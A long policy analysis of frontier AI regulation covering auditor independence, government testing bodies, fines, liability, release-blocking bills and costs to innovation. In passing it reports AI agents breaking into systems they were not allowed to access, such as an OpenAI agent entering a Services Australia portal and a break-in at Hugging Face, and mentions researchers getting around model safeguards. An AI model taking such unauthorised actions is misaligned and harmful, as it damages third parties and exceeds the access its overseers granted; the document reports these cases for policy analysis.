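The pollution result is less secure than the result on honesty. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding. The regulator nevertheless reformed the system in 2015 and required random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the trial, notes that the new scheme cited the study.

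### Which of the reforms could work for AI

The researchers made the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reports of pollution jumped when the auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor could take the higher pay and keep filing false reports.

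Having an outside party assign auditors would be easy to copy, and AB 1 already proposes a version of this. The state might assign an AI auditor to a developer for several years, since the auditor needs time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for financial auditors for the same reason. With only a handful of qualified auditors, random selection would matter less than it did in Gujarat, but the developer still couldn't choose its own auditor.

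A central fund would also be easy to set up. Illinois can already charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act, and it could collect audit fees the same way. The developers would still pay for the audits, but no auditor would have to please a particular client.

Repeat checks are harder for AI than for pollution in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. A second AI auditor could confirm that a test took place on the recorded date, or rerun it on a saved copy of the model, but two competent experts could honestly disagree about whether a framework was adequate. There are also too few developers to recheck a random fifth of them each year, so the state would do better to recheck a random sample of individual findings from every audit.

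Auditors should be paid for accuracy only on findings that have a right answer. If they earned more for agreeing with a second opinion on a matter of judgment, they would learn to give the conventional opinion, which would be dangerous in a field where that opinion may be wrong.

Reforms in other markets have been smaller. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, with power to investigate and fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also favored making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, companies hired their own auditors. They note that auditors in a market with few firms may have more reason to protect their reputations, but think recent American history shows that this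 isn't enough.

### Who could do the work

Few organizations can audit a frontier developer well. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to shrink the pool of eligible auditors considerably at first. Accounting firms know how to audit but may lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or financial independence. Latham suggests that cybersecurity auditors could acquire the missing skills by 2028.

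In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators, which may provide the first official count of them. That same month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favor of standards for independent evaluators, but many of the signers presumably do research and would not want to become auditors.

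Frontier developers will also have to compete with other AI companies for auditors. Another new California law requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, AI products designed for friendship or emotional support (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Those audits call for somewhat different expertise, but both kinds of audit need people who understand how language models behave.

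Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Such standards exist for financial audits but are only starting to emerge for frontier AI, so the first auditors will partly invent them, possibly in negotiation with the companies that hire them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company as the levels rise.

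AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at risks across the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor working at AAL-4 could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

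Illinois's audit has some features of AAL-2, including access to confidential documents and a review of internal controls, but the law doesn't require any particular level of confidence. Adding that requirement would be a modest amendment and would discourage developers from buying the cheapest audit that satisfies the statute.

Brundage and colleagues would also create an accreditation program for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The paper's dozens of contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that test AI models and could gain work from such a system. Ball, Ramakrishnan and Bommasani also contributed. According to the paper, not every contributor endorses every claim.

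### The danger of false comfort

The most serious argument against audits is that a bad one can be worse than none. A hospital that might have tested an unaudited model carefully may not do so if it sees an auditor's signature. Readers could easily mistake an Illinois audit report that a developer "substantially complied" with a weak framework for a finding that its models are safe. Gujarat's regulator had received signed reports for years before the experiment showed how many were false.

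Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit of audits that a business could cite one in court as evidence that it took reasonable care when it adopted a model. But a superficial audit could also help a business that had not been careful.

One proposal is for auditors to state the limits of each audit, including its scope, the assurance level and the assumptions behind the conclusions. The findings would lapse automatically once a key assumption stopped being true, and a new release or a serious incident would prompt another review. Illinois adopts some of this by requiring the auditor to describe its methods and the information it saw. The law also requires the developer to publish a "high-level summary," which is all that many readers will read, but the engrossed text does not say that the auditor must write it.

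Defenders of audits can also reply that developers already create false comfort when they publish favorable accounts of their own tests, which nobody outside the company has checked. The Gujarat trial supports both this reply and the objection. The old audits were bad, but the regulator could improve them. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300. The stronger conclusion from the trial is that a legislature should fix how auditors are hired before relying on their reports.

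### Government testers

A government testing body is funded by taxpayers, so it does not depend on developers for payment. It is also well placed to test whether a model can help with weapons, because the government holds the secret information needed to judge whether the model's answers are accurate. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the American and British institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. But they do not want to rely on governments alone for the necessary skill and speed.

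The American body, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the department hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

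CAISSI's independence from the White House is in dispute. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials said CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

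Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to increase its funding. But ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance with the September accord. If the White House presents the accord as a success, it would have some reason to dislike a test result that showed otherwise.

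Britain's example suggests that government testers don't need to be formally separate from ministers. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and developers have generally given it access by agreement, whereas the European Commission can demand access. The institute has far more money than CAISSI, so it can hire more of the few people who can do this work.

CAISSI's silence about its tests is a better reason for concern than who it reports to. If it published its methods and results, outside experts could look for signs that someone had softened them. It would still have to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, but it could say which models it had tested, for which dangers, and whether the developer had fixed the problems it found.

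## Fines, liability and the power to stop a release

None of the three state laws would let officials stop the release of a new American model, even if government testers found that it could help design a pathogen. A state could later fine the developer for breaking certain duties, and injured people could sue. Congress is considering bills that would let the federal government block such a release.

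### What a fine has to outweigh

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), analyzed lawbreaking as a gamble. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If regulators catch and fine one violation in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain to deter such a company.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is roughly $95,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum fines with this revenue.

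| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $50 billion | Time to take in that much revenue | Largest gain the fine deters, if one violation in ten leads to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes | $100,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days | $150 million |

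If a developer of this size skipped a promised test to release a model a week early, and the early release added 1 percent to that week's sales, it would gain about $9.6 million. California's fine would not deter it even if the attorney general were certain to win. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the company thought it had more than about a 0.6 percent chance of paying.

This comparison somewhat overstates the EU's fines, because the maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company was smaller, and the Commission can impose less than the maximum. It may also understate California's, because the $1 million limit applies to each violation, and one skipped test might also produce a misleading model report. But even the fines for three violations would total less than an hour's sales.

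Audits and whistleblowers make a fine more likely, but even a guaranteed fine of $1 million deters only violations worth less than $1 million to the company. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act set fines at the same $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so it would have brought the same weakness into federal law.

A daily fine costs a company more the longer it stalls. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would bar companies from deploying certain advanced models unless they went through a federal testing program. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. For OpenAI, that would be about 0.7 percent of revenue for as long as the violation lasted.

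### Costs the arithmetic leaves out

Large customers often require their suppliers to obey the law, and a proven violation may let them cancel a contract or claim damages. If customers who provide 0.1 percent of OpenAI's revenue left, the company would lose $50 million a year, fifty times California's maximum fine. A lawsuit can also make embarrassing internal messages public, take up executives' time and help other people sue.

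A defender of SB 53 could therefore plausibly argue that a company that sells itself as careful has far more to fear from an official finding that it broke its safety promises than from the fine. The argument is weaker for a company that never claimed to be careful, and customers have only a weak reason to punish a supplier for a risk that falls mostly on strangers. The reputational harm also depends on publicity. If the attorney general never brings a case, the company may avoid both that harm and the fine.

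### Who can enforce the laws, and who has

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois will enforce their states' acts once those take effect in 2027. The European Commission can impose fines itself, and companies can challenge them in the EU's courts.

By early December 2026, none of these officials had announced a fine under the new laws. SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, and the Commission had gained the power to fine developers four months earlier. This short record is hard to interpret because there would be few or no fines whether every developer complied or officials couldn't detect violations.

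California sued OpenAI in November over incidents the company had allegedly hidden, relying on public nuisance and unfair competition law. Unfair competition law may be the greater threat because, although the maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation, a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations.

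### Old powers applied to new conduct

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also relying on an old law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

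Congress has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Because a likely injury is enough, the FTC could in principle act on a near miss that SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out. It can also compel a company to hand over documents, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do.

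Consumer protection law fits AI developers imperfectly. It protects consumers, but AI can also harm outsiders such as Services Australia, which was not an OpenAI customer when the company's agent broke into its portal. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It first obtains an order governing the company's conduct, and can then seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it, about 9 percent of its revenue in the previous year. That penalty is far larger than any in the state AI laws, but it came seven years after the order. FTC orders also commonly last 20 years, which is a long time to hold an AI developer to the same terms.

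In June 2026 the Commerce Department used another old power, export control, when it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter," which tells a company that a particular product needs an export license. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards, and calls it the first direct use of export controls on model weights. For a company that sells worldwide, such a requirement can work almost like a veto. But export law governs which foreigners may receive a technology, and a model too dangerous to export may be just as dangerous to institutions in the United States, such as hospitals.

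These examples suggest that the government has some power over AI developers even before Congress acts. Developers might still prefer a new statute. A company can read SB 53 to learn what it must publish, but it can only guess what the FTC will consider unfair or when the Commerce Department will send a letter.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law lets injured people collect compensation. In a negligence claim, they must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. They don't have to prove carelessness under strict liability, which American courts apply to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to some defective products.

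Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. It would save $20 million in accident costs on average, so a reasonable developer would buy it. Under negligence, a court would have to work this out after an accident, without any accepted standard of care for frontier models. Under strict liability, the developer knows it will pay for any accident, so it has a reason to do the calculation itself, with much better information than a court would have. The drawback is that the developer also pays for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

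Supporters of liability argue that it can adapt without a new statute. In their view, a legislature does not need to predict which safeguard will matter in 2028 if a jury can later decide whether the developer should have used it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The ruling gives the argument some support because it resolved the old product-or-service question, at least in that case, without new legislation from Congress. The case later settled, so it produced no verdict for other developers to study.

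Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the fight over SB 1047, state bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability. The Institute for Security and Technology, however, considers liability for severe harms important because it would attach consequences to a developer's other duties. In its review of a blueprint for federal oversight, it also concludes that nobody has yet turned the principle into a workable standard.

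Causation is one difficulty, because courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. An attacker might have a 40 percent chance of making a weapon from textbooks and other tools, and a chatbot might raise that to 60 percent. If the attack succeeds, the chance that it succeeded because of the chatbot is only one in three (20 divided by 60), so the victims would lose. Under this test, a developer is liable only if its model more than doubled the danger. The victims would also need the chat logs, which the developer holds.

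A second difficulty is that a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a $200 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society. But a company with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so even under strict liability the precaution is worth only $50 million to the company, which will not buy it.

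Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, as American law does for nuclear plants, although an insurer can go bankrupt too. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. Companies would then pay for catastrophic risk while they were still solvent. But a jury would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and experts' estimates of such risks differ enormously.

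Finally, although the threat of a lawsuit can make a developer more careful beforehand, a judge can't undo an epidemic by awarding damages.

### Safe harbors for companies that disclose

A safe harbor protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets specified conditions. The RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would offer one to developers whose models assist professionals such as doctors and lawyers. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes the trade as "transparency as the price of limited liability." To qualify, developers would have to disclose information about their training data and how they evaluated the model.

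This approach has an advantage over the mandatory disclosures that xAI is challenging in court. A company that wants to keep its secrets can decline the offer and risk a jury verdict, so it has a weaker argument that the state is forcing it to speak. Disclosure could also help doctors decide when to trust a model.

But a developer can publish a weakness without fixing it. If it disclosed that its model often missed a rare cancer, a safe harbor could protect it from lawsuits by the patients whose cancers the model missed. Those patients could still sue their doctors, but might lose if the doctors had reasonably relied on the model. A broad safe harbor would be even worse for catastrophic risk, because most of the victims would never have seen the disclosure or chosen the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's version of liability for severe harms allows no blanket safe harbor.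 A legislature that wants one anyway should at least require developers to meet a safety standard as well as publish information.

### Three ways to keep a model off the market

A law can prohibit dangerous releases and let the developer judge whether its own model is too dangerous to release, as SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have done. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models. A law can instead let officials block a release, which goes ahead unless they object. Under licensing, nobody may release a model until officials approve it.

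Blocking and licensing have very different effects when an agency has too few staff to examine new models. With only a power to block, the agency lets every release go ahead. Under a licensing law, the same shortage holds up every release until officials review the application or start approving applications they haven't properly read.

Support for licensing rose and fell quickly. OpenAI publicly endorsed licenses for powerful models in 2023, but CSIS later found an emerging consensus for publishing safety frameworks instead. In early 2026, according to IAPP, the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI." President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary national security assessments and, Mills reports, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

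Six months later, Congress had three serious bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
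| Who tests the model | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What the model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
| How officials can stop it | Block a dangerous model | Refuse a license | Block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders to halt |

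None of the three would override stronger state laws. The SAFE draft is the only one with formal backing from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican. Trahan introduced an earlier version of FRONTIER in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte and four other members, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The earlier version came seven weeks after the draft Great American AI Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls "fast for Congress on anything." It would already have let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

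The SAFE draft also contains the most ambitious liability rules. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then seek compensation for a break-in like the one in July without showing that anyone at OpenAI had intended it. The rule would fit less well if a terrorist deliberately used a model to design a weapon, because the model would have done what its user intended. A Senate draft reported in September took a more traditional route. It would write a duty of care, the rule behind negligence, into a federal AI statute and add a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

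The draft's most unusual provision would let officials require a company to keep the rate at which its models' capabilities grow within set bounds and to maintain meaningful human oversight of its work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. The provision responds more directly than any other law or bill so far to the worry that AI could improve itself faster than regulators can learn.

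Other proposals deal with models already in use. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, so a power to act before release matters most for open-weight models.

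### Whether the government can judge

The sponsors' first objection is that AI companies now write their own rules. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), complaining that the companies do so while their models break into other companies' systems. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves.

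Binding standards would also limit the incentive SB 53 gives developers to promise less, since no developer could go below the government's minimum. A careful company would be less likely to lose customers by delaying a release, because its rivals would have to pass the same tests.

The case against requiring approval before release is that nobody yet knows how to write the standard. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is difficult to measure and changes too quickly for legislation to keep pace. He would rely on competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But a private verifier has to use the same immature tests as a government one, and has to find clients. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier companies, government testing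 could be faster and more independent. It adds that an approval requirement constrains companies only to the extent that the agency can keep up with releases.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a regulator's tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also fail 10 percent of the safe ones. The regulator would block 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, so about 70 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. It would also approve one dangerous model, which would go on sale with the government's endorsement. Licensing might still be well worth it if each mistaken refusal delayed a release by a few weeks and each dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but not if the dangers were mostly imaginary. People who disagree about licensing often disagree more about how serious the dangers are than about how good the tests are.

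Regulators don't need to certify models as safe to stop one that is clearly dangerous. Tests can reveal a danger but can't rule one out, so current science supports a power to block releases better than it supports a license that the public will read as proof of safety.

Anthropic circulated a draft AI safety bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* that the draft takes effect only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model.

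The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would have no government evaluators inside the companies to identify which models to stop.

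## What the rules cost in slower innovation

A law that can stop a dangerous model can also delay or prevent a useful one. Critics of AI regulation usually call this stifling innovation, a phrase that combines at least four separate drawbacks.

### Four costs and a possible benefit

A company can spend money on lawyers, engineers and auditors to meet the rules without delaying any product. SB 53's model report should cause little delay, because it is due by the day of release and staff can write most of it while they are still testing the model. A license that officials must grant before release could add weeks or months.

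Third, the rules keep some projects from starting, because developers expect compliance to cost more than the projects would earn. This loss is the hardest to observe, because a product that was never built has no customers who would notice its absence.

The fourth cost is that large developers gain market power, because writing a safety framework takes about as much work at a medium-sized company as at a huge one. A $2 million compliance program would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, but 0.004 percent for one with $50 billion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018, had a similar effect for a while. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15 percent in the week after it took effect, and mostly dropped the smaller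 ones. State AI laws reduce this problem by exempting companies below a revenue threshold from the heaviest duties.

Rules can also encourage innovation. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find better methods they would otherwise have overlooked. Safeguards may also make customers more willing to try a technology. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of Illinois's AI bill, made this argument about cars, electricity and air travel, as Dougherty reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The benefit from frontier AI laws is probably small so far. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether a model reads scans correctly, and a report on catastrophic risk wouldn't cover that.

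### The case for permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a longtime writer for the Technology Liberation Front, made the best-known general case against early regulation in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict which experiments will succeed, so society learns most when many people are free to try things.
2. Rules designed around worst cases also prevent the best cases, and the public never sees what it lost.
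3. People adapt to most new technologies, and existing law can deal with the harms that remain after they appear.
4. Therefore innovators should not have to ask permission, and anyone who wants to restrict a technology must first show that it would do serious harm.

The argument for trial and error is most persuasive when the experimenter suffers the consequences of failure. OpenAI's agent broke into the portal of Services Australia, which had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Other people learn from errors only if they hear about them, so this is also a decent argument for incident reporting.

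The second premise is true, but the losses from having no rule can be just as hard to see. Nobody can count the customers who avoided a product because they didn't trust it, or the safety devices that no company had a reason to invent. The premise also matters much more for some rules than for others. SB 53, for example, does not forbid any model, so it is hard to name a best case that it prevents.

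The third premise has a mixed record. People did adapt to steamboats and cigarettes, but only after many deaths. Existing law also works badly when victims can't prove what caused their injury, or when the damage exceeds the company's assets.

Even if all three premises are true, under the conclusion critics must prove that a model is dangerous, while the developer has most of the evidence. If the developer may keep that evidence secret, critics can hardly ever meet the burden of proof. Thierer prefers transparency and labeling to prohibitions, so the argument applies mainly to licensing and has much less force against disclosure laws.

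Thierer's favorite historical example is the internet. In the 1990s the US government mostly left online business alone, and American companies came to dominate it. But Europe also had less money for start-ups, and still does. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that venture capital averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU over the past decade, against 0.7 percent in the United States. The comparison can't separate the effect of light regulation from that of more capital.

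### When a harm can't be undone

Thierer allows an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The worst AI risks would be irreversible and catastrophic, but experts disagree widely about how probable they are. If a harm must meet every condition, the exception excludes irreversible catastrophes that are unlikely.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when a decision can't be reversed and better information is on its way. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $10 billion in benefits if the model is safe and $80 billion in damage if it is dangerous, and that there is a 10 percent chance it is dangerous. Publishing now would be worth $1 billion on average. If a year of testing would show whether the model is safe but reduce the benefits by a fifth, the developer could wait and publish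 only a safe model, which would be worth $7.2 billion on average.

This result holds only if the tests settle something during the year. Otherwise the delay just loses benefits. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before a drug that AI helped discover reaches them. So the argument gives no general reason to go slowly. It is strongest when an act can't be undone, such as publishing weights, and someone is running the tests.

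### What happened to apps, start-ups and French firms

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent.

Some of the missing apps would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps. That figure excludes any value people place on their privacy, so it doesn't measure whether the law was worth it.

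A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that GDPR caused the drop in apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and the Play Store lost 116,654 of them in one day in the spring of 2018, more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop in its total.

The reply seriously weakens the finding about apps that disappeared, but it is less convincing about the drop in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that new entries also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's cleanup can't explain. They still had no unaffected group for comparison, because GDPR applied to apps from anywhere that handled Europeans' data.

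In a survey of 650 German app developers, nearly half mentioned additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could not reach developers who had quit altogether.

Investors also seem to have become more cautious. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares venture deals in the EU with deals elsewhere, before and after GDPR. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports the study's main result, that the number of monthly deals for EU ventures fell 26.1 percent relative to American ones in roughly the first year. The drop was about 31 percent for companies that relied heavily on data and 30.3 percent for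 companies up to three years old. The drop was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

A comparison like this can exaggerate the worldwide loss. Suppose Europe and America each had 100 deals a month, and 15 moved from Europe to America. Europe would then have 85 deals and America 115, which is 26 percent fewer for Europe than for America, although the total had not changed. Some money probably did move, but the study found a similar drop when it compared Europe with countries other than the United States, so a shift to American start-ups is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

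In their 2025 study, Jia and colleagues compared American and European investors. The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 percent relative to deals in US ventures. Deals by European investors fell by 12.98 percent, but that result was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors. This pattern fits the idea that investment fell partly because of uncertainty about the rules, since a local partner can better judge what regulators will accept.

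*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studies the duties French companies take on when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. Many companies stay just below 50. The paper finds that these companies were less likely to innovate, presumably because a successful invention would make them grow past the threshold. When demand rose in their export markets, most companies innovated more, but those just under the threshold increased their innovation much less.

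They estimated from these patterns that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7 percent. That would lower annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The loss was confined to minor improvements, because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway would rather do it with a major invention.

This is the most convincing of the studies because it compares similar companies under the same government and a second test supports its finding. But the 5.7 percent figure comes from an economic model, and a different model might give another number. The researchers also caution in VoxEU's *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* that the rules could still bring a net benefit if people value job security highly enough.

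### How much of this applies to frontier developers

| | GDPR | French rules at 50 employees | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data | Companies that reach 50 employees | A few developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million |
| What must change | How the business collects data and, often, how it earns money | How the company deals with its workers | What the company publishes and reports |
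| Maximum fine | 4 percent of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger | Not part of the study | $1 million per violation |

The 47 percent drop in new apps after GDPR is a poor forecast for AI models. Besides adding paperwork, GDPR limited targeted advertising, which paid for many apps, and 38 percent of the surveyed developers who relied on ads reported lower revenue. SB 53 doesn't restrict how developers make money. Legal advice is also easier to justify for a frontier model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train than for an app that earns a few hundred dollars a year, which may not be worth even an hour with a lawyer.

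Some of the findings carry over to AI laws. Investors disliked not knowing what would count as compliance, and frontier AI laws contain phrases, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk," that no court has yet interpreted. Thresholds can also affect large companies. A developer with $490 million in revenue has a small incentive to delay booking its next contract until January to stay under SB 53's $500 million threshold for the year. California's training-data law, AB 2013, resembles GDPR much more than SB 53 does because it applies to companies of any size.

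Estimates of what frontier AI laws cost developers are scarce. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the work involved in New York's original RAISE bill. They estimated about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At $300 an hour, 2,800 hours come to $840,000, less than 0.2 percent of $500 million. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but even if these are several times too low, the cost is small for a company this size.

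Europe's official estimates cover high-risk uses such as hiring software. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together about 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank skeptical of tech regulation, put the total cost of the Act at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, who had produced the figures behind that calculation, replied that it applied a worst-case cost to far too many companies.

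Licensing would mostly cause delay at large developers, and none of this measures the cost of that delay. The best-known studies of regulation and innovation don't establish it.

### The patchwork dispute

Companies also complain that 50 states could write 50 different laws. So far the three state laws on frontier AI are similar. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers to build one compliance program for all three states around the strictest deadlines. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a governance framework meant to fit all three laws.

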